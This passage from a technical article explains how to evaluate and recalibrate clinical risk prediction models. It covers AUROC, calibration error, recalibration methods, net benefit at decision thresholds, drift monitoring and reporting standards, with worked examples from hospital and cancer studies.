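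No universal cut-offs define "high" and "low" in the table below. An evaluator can compare a model's SCE with the value a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same patients, and its AUROC with those of other models for the same patients and outcome.

| AUROC | SCE | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model ranks patients well and its probabilities are close to the observed frequencies on average. | The calibration curve and class error for each outcome, especially rare ones, whose errors barely affect SCE |
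| High | High | The order is right but the probabilities are not, perhaps because of the training objective, rebalancing, drift or a different event rate. | The O:E ratio, the calibration slope, the training method and the event rates in the development and local data |
| Low | Low | The model adds little to the base rate, or the outcome is hard to predict from the available data. | The spread of the predictions and the Brier score or log loss of the base-rate model |
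| Low | High | The model has probably failed to transfer, has overfitted badly or is receiving faulty data. | Missing predictors, units and outcome definitions, before any attempt at recalibration |

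## Correcting the probabilities and checking the correction

A hospital can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. Recalibration fits a simple function that converts each predicted probability into a corrected one. It can't add information that the model lacks. If the function is strictly increasing, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk and the AUROC doesn't change.

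### The procedure

1. Divide the patients into three sets, for training, recalibration and testing, and keep all of one patient's predictions in the same set. If the model comes from elsewhere, take the last two sets from the hospital that will use it.
2. In the recalibration set, draw a calibration curve and calculate the O:E ratio and calibration slope for each outcome. Choose a method that suits these errors and the number of events.
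3. Fit the method to the recalibration set, then fix its parameters.
4. Apply it to the test set. Calculate SCE, the calibration curve and AUROC for each outcome, and the Brier score, both before and after the correction.
5. Compare the corrected model's SCE with the simulated SCE of a perfectly calibrated model that makes the same predictions.

If there are too few patients for three sets, the evaluator can fit the correction on four fifths of the held-out patients, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing.

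The ADNEX results show why the test patients must be new. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian tumour model with a logistic regression.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |

The O:E ratio and slope both equal 1 to three decimal places, as they always do when a logistic regression is tested on the data used to fit it. The researchers therefore seem to have fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women. With ten groups and that many patients, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of somewhat under 0.03, so the value of 0.017 makes the correction look better than it is. But a correction with only two fitted parameters can't overfit 894 patients by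 much, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Every strictly proper measure (one that only the true probabilities can optimise) improved. (The paper reports that log loss rose from 370 to 377, but its log-likelihood of −337 shows that the second figure should be 337.) Accuracy fell because the corrected risks are higher, which put more women with benign tumours above the 10% threshold. Specificity dropped from 64% to 42%, while sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, but choosing a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is worse. Net benefit at that threshold hardly changed (0.443 before, 0.444 after).

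### Methods for one outcome

The simplest correction adds a constant *a* to the log-odds of every prediction, which multiplies the predicted odds by $e^a$. It suits a model whose predicted risks are consistently too high or consistently too low, for example after rebalancing or a move to a hospital with a different event rate. In the earlier rebalancing example, an *a* of −2.94 would turn a predicted 50% back into 5%.

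Even one number needs a fair amount of data. The standard error of *a* is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

where $p_i$ is the corrected risk of patient *i*. For 100 patients with risks near 10%, this is 0.33, enough to turn a correct 10% into 7% or 13%. For 500 patients it is 0.15.

Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, also changes the spread:

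$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

A *b* below 1 makes predictions less extreme, and one above 1 makes them more extreme. The method can therefore correct the extreme predictions caused by overfitting, as well as predictions that are too high or too low overall, but it can't correct a calibration curve that bends in the middle. A negative *b* reverses the ranking of the patients. When recalibrating boosted trees, Ebrahim avoided this by keeping the raw scores whenever *b* was zero or negative.

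Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the patients by predicted risk, starts with each patient's own outcome (0 or 1), and merges neighbours whenever a higher prediction has a lower observed frequency. Suppose five patients, from lowest to highest risk, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The middle three merge into a group with a frequency of one third, so the corrected risks are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. The last patient gets a risk of 100% based on a single event. The method therefore needs far more data than logistic recalibration. It also creates ties, which can change the AUROC.

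### Errors that differ between outcomes

Temperature scaling fits only one number, *T*, for all the outcomes. With two outcomes, it is logistic recalibration with *a* fixed at 0 and *b* equal to 1/*T*. It always leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, so it can't undo rebalancing. With three or more outcomes, it never changes which one the model rates most likely for a patient, so it can't repair an error in which outcome comes first. In group C of the ward example, the model rated death the most likely outcome, but 8 patients died and 10 were still in hospital.

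Giving each outcome its own intercept solves that problem. The next table shows both corrections applied to the ward data, each fitted by maximum likelihood to all 100 patients. The probabilities are rounded.

| Correction | Group C: discharged, in hospital, died | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06, 0.32, 0.62 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling (*T* = 0.96) | 0.06, 0.32, 0.63 | 0.063 |
| One intercept per outcome | 0.10, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.027 |
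| Observed frequencies | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | – |

The best temperature is close to 1 because groups A and B need slightly more extreme predictions and group C needs more moderate ones. The separate intercepts cut SCE by more than half, to 0.027, but this figure is not trustworthy because it was measured on the same patients used to fit the intercepts. It is even below the SCE of about 0.05 that chance alone would produce.

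Vector scaling gives each outcome its own intercept and multiplier, which it applies to the model's raw scores. Dirichlet scaling, which Kull and colleagues proposed, fits a multinomial regression on the logarithms of all the predicted probabilities, so a patient's predicted chance of discharge can help correct the predicted risk of death.

An evaluator can also recalibrate each outcome separately against the rest and then divide each corrected probability by their total so that they add up to 1. For example, corrected probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 add up to 1.10, and dividing by that gives 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. The division partly undoes the separate corrections, so the evaluator has to check calibration after it.

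| Method | Free parameters, three outcomes | Errors it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | The same excess or lack of spread in all outcomes |
| One intercept per outcome | 2 | A different overall level for each outcome |
| Vector scaling | 5 | A different level and spread for each outcome |
| Separate logistic recalibration | 6 | The same, apart from the final division |
| Dirichlet scaling | 8 | Also some errors that depend on the other probabilities |
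| Separate isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Any rising curve for each outcome, apart from the final division |

With 100 outcomes, Dirichlet scaling has almost 10,000 free parameters and needs a penalty to keep them small. For three or four outcomes and a few hundred patients, separate intercepts or vector scaling are more realistic. The number of patients with the rarest outcome limits how many parameters can be estimated; for example, eight deaths in a recalibration set are too few to estimate a separate slope for death.

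All of these methods use only the predicted probabilities. In the earlier pooling example, the model gave the same risk on day 1 and day 7, so any correction based on the prediction alone would also give the same risk on both days. The correction needs a separate intercept for each landmark time or group of neighbouring days.

### Results in clinical models

*INTERVenE* (2026) used the first 48 hours of hospital records to predict six complications over the following 12 days in patients with diabetes. Oded and Shahar fitted a separate temperature for each complication on 8,562 validation admissions and tested them on another 8,562. The encoder version of the model outputs each risk directly, while the other version generates a possible future course for the patient and takes the highest risk along the way.

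| Outcome | Encoder: ECE before | After | Generated course: ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Kidney injury | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Hyperglycaemia | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Severe hyperglycaemia | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Hypoglycaemia | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.075 |

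The encoder was already well calibrated. Scaling lowered its ECE for five of the six outcomes and raised it by 0.0009 for the sixth, hypoglycaemia. Chance alone produces gaps of at least 0.002 in a test set of this size, so the increase is not evidence that scaling made calibration worse.

The generated courses show a limit of temperature scaling, which left an error of 0.075. Only 2.7% of patients had severe hypoglycaemia, so underestimation can explain at most 0.027 of that error. The rest is overestimation, as expected when the score is the highest of many risks. An intercept would have lowered these risks directly. The paper's two calibration tables also contain opposite explanations of *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls predictions towards 50%, so it indicates that the original model was overconfident.

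Platt scaling made a larger difference to RAVEN, a model trained on hospital records to predict the events of a patient's next visit. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict the onset of seven diseases without training it on those tasks. At two years, the Brier score of its raw probabilities was about 15% worse than that of a baseline giving everyone the average risk. After Platt scaling, the mean ECE on the test set fell from 0.0132 to 0.00085, and the Brier score was 1.5% better than the baseline's. The AUROC did not change. Isotonic regression, which had plenty of data from a validation set of more than 190,000 patients, improved calibration about as much, with small changes in the AUROC for dementia.

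Recalibration can also make models so similar in calibration that it no longer helps to choose between them. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer, boosted trees and a logistic regression on eight groups of outcomes, such as kidney disease and fungal infections. They applied Platt scaling separately to each model and outcome group. On the test set, the three models' calibration curves nearly coincided and stayed close to the diagonal, apart from slight overestimation at the highest risks. But the transformer had a higher AUROC than both other models for six of the eight groups.

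The researchers in that study trained the transformer with a weighted focal loss and scored each group of diagnoses by the highest probability among them, so the raw scores were not really probabilities. Platt scaling can turn such a score into a usable probability. But the test set had only 390 patients and 21 cases of myelodysplastic syndrome, the outcome with the largest difference in AUROC (0.71 for the transformer, 0.60 for the logistic regression). Calibration curves based on so few events can't show that the models are equally well calibrated for rare outcomes.

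### How many local patients

Ebrahim tested how much local data logistic recalibration needs, using tabular foundation models and a logistic regression. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual risk (the ICI), with actual risk estimated in the first two rows and known exactly in the simulations.

| Setting | Before | After recalibration on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke trial, event rate 80% in development, 55% locally | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
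| Sepsis data, event rate 4.9% in development, 19% locally | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |
| Simulation, logistic regression developed on 200 patients, event rate 3% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Simulation, models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population | Already small | Up to 0.011 worse |

With 500 patients, recalibration removed most of the error caused by a change in event rate. It made calibration worse in the last row because the original models had little error to remove and the recalibration sample introduced new error.

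Recalibrating on only 100 patients usually increased the error in the simulations. One foundation model, TabPFN-3.5, had an error of 0.015 when developed on 500 patients at an event rate of 10%, and recalibration on 100 patients raised it to 0.035. This is about what we would expect from the standard errors above. Isotonic regression was the worst recalibration method with both 100 and 500 patients.

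Ebrahim advises hospitals to use 500 or more of their own patients for logistic recalibration if the model was developed on few people or in a different population, and not to recalibrate if it was developed on many patients from the same population. The number of events matters more than the number of patients, so 500 patients are not enough for every outcome. At an event rate of 1%, they would include about five events.

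### When the measure matches the method too closely

Histogram binning replaces every prediction in a bin with the observed frequency in that bin. Calibration error measures the gap between the predictions and the observed frequency in each bin, so it is zero by construction if the evaluator uses the same bins and the same patients for the correction and the check. On new patients the error is no longer zero, but histogram binning still has an advantage on this measure.

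If a method corrects only the probability of the most likely class, the ECE can fall close to zero while the probabilities of the other classes stay wrong. A reader who saw only the ECE would think the problem was solved. SCE can also favour methods that correct what it measures. In the rankings by Nixon and colleagues described earlier, a method that corrects each class in separate bins came first by SCE but only sixth by ECE.

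A correction can even make a model worse without changing its calibration error. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 2% risk of death for 500 patients and an 8% risk for another 500. Histogram binning with ten equal-width bins puts all of them in the lowest bin and assigns everyone a 5% risk. The calibration error is zero before and after, but the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50 and the Brier score rises from 0.0466 to 0.0475.

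The same caution applies to logistic recalibration, which targets the intercept and slope. In Ebrahim's real datasets, a test sensitive to other shapes of error still rejected calibration in 37% to 100% of the samples after recalibration. An evaluator should therefore include at least one measure that the recalibration method does not target. The Brier score, the AUROC and a smooth curve for each outcome are enough in most cases, along with SCE in a different number of bins if the method used bins.

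### When to recalibrate again

A correction goes out of date like any other part of a model. Some hospitals recalibrate on a schedule, as Veterans Affairs does every year, and others wait until monitoring detects drift.

Miscalibration takes longer to detect when events are rare. If 500 patients a month receive a prediction and 2% have the event, about ten events occur each month, and chance alone could easily move the monthly O:E ratio to 0.7 or 1.3. The hospital also has to wait for outcomes, so if a model predicts two years ahead, the hospital can only check predictions made at least two years ago.

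The hospital's choice of test also affects how often it detects errors. Ebrahim compared 11 tests on simulated predictions with known errors. When the average error was five percentage points, a test of the overall level alone detected it 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the Cox test, which checks the intercept and slope together. When the average error was one percentage point, the Cox test detected it only about 40% of the time. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes.

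Ebrahim also tried an automatic rule that recalibrated a model whenever the Cox test rejected calibration, then raised a flag if a second test (EDGE, which looks for several typical shapes of error) still found a problem. The flags were right 86% to 88% of the time. But the absence of a flag after an automatic correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, because only about half of the models that the rule recalibrated and did not flag were adequately calibrated.

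Van Calster and colleagues raise a more basic objection to automatic recalibration, arguing that miscalibration is often a sign that researchers need to understand the setting better, and not only a fault of the model. Several causes of drift call for a response other than automatic recalibration.

- A laboratory changes its units, or a predictor stops arriving. The kidney disease models that failed in Boston, where seven predictors were missing, ranked patients hardly better than chance. Recalibrating them would have given nearly everyone the average risk. SCE would have looked excellent, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the missing data.
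- Staff start to record an outcome differently. If doctors code more cases as sepsis, recalibration raises every patient's predicted risk although the patients are no sicker.
- The overall level is right but two groups have opposite errors. A single correction for all patients leaves both groups wrong.
- The model itself changes the outcomes. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of deterioration, staff treat everyone above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 10 patients deteriorate. Automatic recalibration lowers the prediction to 10%, the treatment stops, and 20 patients deteriorate the next time.

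The last case is the hardest to detect because the data look the same as they would if the model had overestimated the risk. An evaluator needs to know who received treatment because of the model, and what would probably have happened to them without the treatment.

Automatic updates are easiest to defend when they change only the intercept, when the calibration slope and AUROC have been stable, and when the staff know why the event rate changed. In other cases, the monitoring system should alert a person, who checks the inputs, the outcome definition and recent changes in treatment before anyone adjusts the probabilities. If the AUROC has also fallen, the hospital probably needs to repair the data or retrain the model, since recalibration can't restore the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

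## Judging and reporting a model for clinical use

Good ranking and accurate probabilities make good decisions more likely, but neither AUROC nor SCE reflects what staff do with a prediction or how much harm a wrong decision causes. An evaluation can include these factors by using decision thresholds and net benefit.

### What a decision threshold means

The decision threshold *t* is the predicted risk at or above which staff act, for example by calling a senior doctor. (In this section, *t* does not stand for the landmark time.) Suppose that acting brings a benefit *B* to a patient who would have the event and a harm *H* to a patient who would not. For a patient with a true risk *q*, acting is worthwhile if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*. The two are equal when *q*/(1 − *q*) = *H*/*B*, so anyone who chooses a threshold also chooses a ratio of harm to benefit:

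$$\frac{H}{B}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, up to 19 unnecessary operations are accepted per cancer treated, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

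Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine, and implies that the best threshold is the event rate. On the ward, where 13% of patients died, the threshold would be 13% both for phoning a senior doctor and for transferring a patient to intensive care, although a needless transfer does far more harm than a needless call.

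### Net benefit on the ward

Net benefit counts the true positives (TP, flagged patients who have the event) and subtracts the false positives (FP, flagged patients who do not), weighted by the ratio of harm to benefit:

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The standard comparisons are treating everyone and treating no one, which has a net benefit of 0. A model is useful at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than both.

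In the ward example, the predicted risks of death are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.62 in groups A, B and C. At a threshold of 0.15, staff flag groups B and C, which contain 11 patients who died and 39 who survived. The net benefit is 0.11 − 0.39 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.041. With corrected predictions of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40, which match the observed frequencies, staff flag only group C, and the net benefit rises to 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.059.

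| Threshold | Flagged by original risks | Net benefit | Flagged by corrected risks | Net benefit | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B, C | 0.089 | B, C | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 0.15 | B, C | 0.041 | C | 0.059 | −0.024 |
| 0.30 | C | 0.029 | C | 0.029 | −0.243 |
| 0.50 | C | −0.040 | No one | 0 | −0.740 |

At a threshold of 0.50, using the original model is worse than treating no one, because 12 of the 20 patients it selects survive. The AUROC for death is 0.78 for both sets of predictions and does not depend on the threshold.

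A difference in net benefit is easier to understand as a number of patients. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’*, which concerns a model for surgical patients, translates an advantage of 0.8 per 1,000 patients into about 8 more true positives per 10,000 operations with no more false positives. On the ward, at a threshold of 0.15, the correction increases net benefit by 0.018, equivalent to 1.8 more true positives per 100 patients with no more false positives. Dividing that increase by the weight of a false positive gives the equivalent of 10 fewer false positives per 100 patients with no loss of true positives.

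These gains are a best case because they were measured on the same 100 patients that the corrected risks came from. If 5 of the 30 patients in group B had died instead of 3, their observed risk would have been 17%, and flagging them at a threshold of 15% would have been correct.

A model's net benefit means little unless it is compared with that of alternatives such as treating everyone. At its 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, only slightly higher than the 0.428 from operating on every woman. The difference is still worth having, since it is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women.

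If a model predicts several outcomes, the evaluator should calculate net benefit separately for each decision the model supports. Staff might use the risk of death to decide when to call a senior doctor and the probability of a continued stay to plan beds, with a different threshold for each. When a model predicts repeatedly, the evaluator can calculate net benefit at each landmark time. If staff can take the action only once, the evaluator should count only the first alert for each patient, because otherwise the same patient could add several true positives.

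### Which errors change decisions

A wrong probability changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the predicted risk and the true risk. The ward model's prediction for group C was too high by 22 percentage points, but this error is harmless at a threshold of 15% because the predicted risk (62%) and the true risk (40%) are both above it. The smaller error in group B is harmful at that threshold, which lies between the predicted risk of 18% and the true risk of 10%.

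SCE can't show how much loss miscalibration causes at a particular decision threshold, because it averages the errors in the probabilities for every patient and outcome. Errors in group B's predicted risk of death account for only 0.008 of the ward model's SCE of 0.065, yet they cause the entire loss at a threshold of 0.15. At a threshold of 0.30, the SCE is the same but miscalibration causes no loss.

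The harm from a wrong decision also depends on how far the patient's true risk is from the threshold. Flagging a patient with true risk *q* adds (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) to the expected number of net true positives. In group B, this is (0.10 − 0.15)/0.85, or −0.059 per patient. Group B makes up 30% of patients, so flagging them gives the loss of 0.018 in the table.

The same formula gives SCE's class errors a limited use, which is to put an upper bound on the loss from miscalibration. When a decision is wrong, the threshold lies between *q* and the predicted risk, so *q* is closer to the threshold than to the prediction. The loss therefore can't exceed the true class error divided by 1 − *t*. For death on the ward at a threshold of 0.15, the bound is 0.068/0.85, or 0.08, and the actual loss is 0.018. A small class error rules out a large loss, provided that errors have not cancelled within bins,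 but the loss can also be small when the class error is large.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, derives a similar formula for everyone above the threshold. If *s* is the share of patients flagged and *r* is their observed event rate, then

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{s}{1-t}\,(r-t)$$

A model beats treating no one exactly when the patients it flags have an event rate above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the patients it doesn't flag have an event rate below the threshold. Hoessly applied this to SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients. A model that used only age and blood pressure did worse than treating everyone at thresholds between about 0.10 and 0.23, because the unflagged patients had an event rate above the threshold.

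Passing both checks does not mean the probabilities are good enough. Flores and colleagues write that a model can support the best decisions at a threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere, as long as the event rate is above the threshold among patients with higher predictions and below it among those with lower ones. The ward model meets both conditions at 0.15, with event rates of 22% and 4%, and still loses 0.018. The 22% is an average that includes group B, whose rate is only 10%. The claim is correct only if the conditions hold at each predicted risk, not just on average.

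Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration can be harmful even when a model beats both default strategies. They advise researchers to consider recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve net benefit.

### How much miscalibration costs

In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) measured the effect of miscalibration on net benefit in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They started with perfect risks, then shifted the log-odds up or down or changed their spread. None of these changes affected the AUROC.

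Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. It sometimes made a model worse than a default strategy, depending on the type of error and the threshold.

| Error in the predictions | Threshold below the event rate | Threshold above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Lower net benefit | Can be worse than treating no one |
| Too low | Can be worse than treating everyone | Lower net benefit |
| Too extreme | Can be worse than treating everyone | Can be worse than treating no one |
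| Too close to the average | Lower net benefit, but never worse than a default | Lower net benefit, but never worse than a default |

The ward model's result at a threshold of 0.50 fits the table, since the threshold is far above the event rate of 13% and the predicted risk for group C is too high. Miscalibration did less damage for models with a higher AUROC and at thresholds close to the event rate. The second finding is compatible with *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, which describes net benefit as especially sensitive to miscalibration of risks close to the threshold. The finding compares the threshold with the event rate of the whole population, while the paper compares it with the risks of individual patients.

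Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation is pointless if the tissue is benign. The researchers developed a model to predict benign tissue using data from 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which many readers would still consider acceptable, but the calibration slope was only 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme.

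The model was worse than assuming that everyone had benign tissue at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than assuming that no one did at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. The second range matters more in practice. Leaving cancer in place is worse than an unnecessary operation, so a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that the tissue is benign before leaving it in place. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges, although the researchers fitted and tested it on the same patients.

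The same pattern appears in published studies. A version of the Framingham score overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in British patients, whose event rates were 6.6% for women and 8.7% for men. At risk thresholds of around 20% and higher, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one.

### Combining calibration, prevalence and costs

Net benefit describes one threshold in one population. A developer who expects to supply many hospitals may not know how common the disease will be in each. Flores and colleagues therefore propose the DCA log score. It is named after decision curve analysis, a method that plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

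The evaluator chooses the ratio of harms and a lowest and highest plausible prevalence. The score is the average net benefit when the predictions are adjusted to each prevalence in that range and the threshold is applied. The averaging is uniform in the log-odds of the prevalence, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gives about equal weight to values above and below 1 in 1,000. The average has a closed formula, which is a log loss in which differences between predictions outside the relevant range have no effect. Unlike SCE, the score measures errors only where they could change a decision, and its unit is the value of one true positive.

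Flores and colleagues tried the method on predictions of death in intensive care. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian patients. The method expresses both differences in the same unit, so they can be compared directly. The researchers caution that the public dataset has too few African American patients and deaths to support general conclusions.

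The score covers only binary outcomes and, like the rebalancing formula, assumes that patients with the same outcome have similar predictor values in every setting. Its version of net benefit gives credit for true negatives instead of subtracting false positives. At a fixed prevalence, this adds the same constant to every model's net benefit, which does not change their ranking but makes the values not comparable with ordinary net benefits.

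### When using the model changes the outcome

Net benefit takes the observed outcomes as given, but, as the previous section explained, acting on a model's predictions can change them.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It uses a model to select those most likely to survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, but fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

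Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive, and the model correctly predicts survival of 70% and 50% for the two groups. The hospital then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 60%, and survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 30%.

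| | AUROC | SCE | Survivors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 0.60 | 0 | 120 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.10 | 100 |
| After recalibration to the new outcomes | 0.70 | 0 | 100 |

The AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more, although 20 more patients die. SCE detects a change at first. But if the hospital recalibrates the model, both measures are at least as good as before, and the patients who would benefit from radiotherapy still don't receive it.

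Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved the conditions under which a model can be harmful yet maintain its AUROC. Their proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no predictor, where either everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. It also shows that AUROC can fall when a model helps patients, because staff start treating those at high risk and the treatment prevents some of their events. A hospital would be mistaken to withdraw the model for this reason.

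They also show that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either nobody's treatment has changed or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Such a model has neither helped nor harmed anyone through its treatment decisions. The recalibrated radiotherapy model is not an exception, because its new predictions would not have been calibrated before the change. Good calibration after deployment is therefore not evidence that a model improves care.

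The best test of a model's effect on patients is a cluster randomised trial, in which some clinicians or wards have access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies when such a trial is impossible. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced provides weaker evidence, because other aspects of care may also have changed.

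### Current guidance

The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures for binary outcomes and recommends four items as essential:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot, preferably a smooth curve
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
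- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

The last item shows at a glance whether the model separates patients at all and how many of them are close to the threshold. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks of women with cancer were more spread out. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration less important when researchers test a model in the population they developed it in than when they test it elsewhere. They also want confidence intervals for every measure except clinical utility. Experts disagree about whether to report them for clinical utility, and Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty in net benefit too.

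TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline on what authors should report about a prediction model. According to the course text *Reporting Standards, TRIPOD+AI, and Clinical Impact*, this includes discrimination with confidence intervals, a calibration plot with the slope and intercept, and net benefit where relevant. A paper can follow the guideline fully and still describe a badly calibrated model.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge the quality of a study through 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One evaluation question is whether they assessed performance appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Two other questions address the rebalancing problem described earlier. If the developers rebalanced the data because the outcome was rare, a reviewer should check that they recalibrated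 the model afterwards and that the evaluators used data with the original event rate.

### A single number or a plot

Machine-learning researchers often compare dozens of models or recalibration methods, so they need a number that a program can calculate and rank. A number also makes the assessment less subjective. According to Eniolade, researchers typically evaluated the calibration of earlier kidney disease models informally, often judging a plot by eye instead of calculating an ECE or Brier score.

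Medical statisticians put the calibration plot first because it shows which predicted risks are too high and which are too low. But the plot, like ECE, depends on how the evaluator groups or smooths the data.

For a decision about one model in one hospital, a calibration curve is more useful than SCE, as the statisticians argue. With the decision threshold marked, the curve shows whether predictions are accurate for patients near the threshold, which an SCE of 0.065 cannot show. A single number such as SCE is more useful for monitoring a model every month or screening a hundred diagnoses for the worst errors. SCE should not be the only criterion for comparing models, as the base-rate model showed. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the Brier score and other strictly proper measures for comparing models on the same patients. SCE can then help to show whether a poor score is due to calibration.

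### How often studies report calibration

Three recent reviews counted how often studies of clinical models assess calibration. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* covers 50 studies, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169.

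| Review | Discrimination | Calibration | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, 2025 | 41 of 50 (82%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Sepsis, 2026 | 64 of 75 (85%) | 38 of 75 (51%) | 37 of 75 (49%) |
| Chronic kidney disease, 2026 | – | 12 of 169 (7%) | – |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The kidney failure review counted only calibration plots, while the chronic kidney disease review also accepted Brier scores. In the chronic kidney disease review, the few studies that assessed calibration mostly predicted a future outcome, and they often had stronger validation designs. Many of the others only classified patients as having the disease or not. Even so, about half of the studies in the other two reviews reported no calibration result, although their models predicted deaths and other serious outcomes.

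Even fewer studies report calibration within subgroups, and *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) found none that did. According to the review, subgroup calibration is a better test than subgroup AUROCs, which can be low merely because patients in a subgroup have similar risks. Nine studies did not state when in treatment the model makes its prediction, so readers can't tell whether the predictors would be available in time.

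### A reporting checklist

The following list extends the guidance above to a model that predicts several outcomes repeatedly.

1. **Use.** State which decision each probability supports, who makes it, and the range of reasonable thresholds. Choose the thresholds from the harms of wrong decisions before looking at the results.
2. **Timing and outcomes.** Give the landmark times and the horizon. Define every outcome, and say whether it is the first event or the patient's state at the horizon. Explain how the analysis handles competing events and unknown outcomes.
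3. **Data.** For each landmark time, give the number of patients and the number with each outcome. Confirm that no patient is in both the development and the test data. Describe any rebalancing and recalibration, and which patients the researchers used for it.
4. **Predicted risks.** Plot the distribution of each probability, separately for patients with and without that outcome.
5. **Discrimination.** Report the one-vs-rest AUROC for each outcome at each landmark time, with confidence intervals from resampling whole patients.
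6. **Calibration curves.** Draw one for each outcome at the main landmark times, mark the decision thresholds, and add the O:E ratio and calibration slope. If there are too many outcomes, show the most important ones.
7. **SCE.** Report it here, as a summary of the curves and not a substitute for them. Give a value for each landmark time, the class errors, the number and type of bins, whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and the value expected from a perfectly calibrated model. For the ward model, this would be: "SCE 0.065 (three outcomes, 100 patients, ten equal-width bins, absolute gaps; expected by chance 0.054). Class errors: discharged 0.050, in hospital 0.078, died 0.068."
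8. **Overall accuracy.** Compare the Brier score or log loss with that of a model that gives everyone the average risks for that landmark time.
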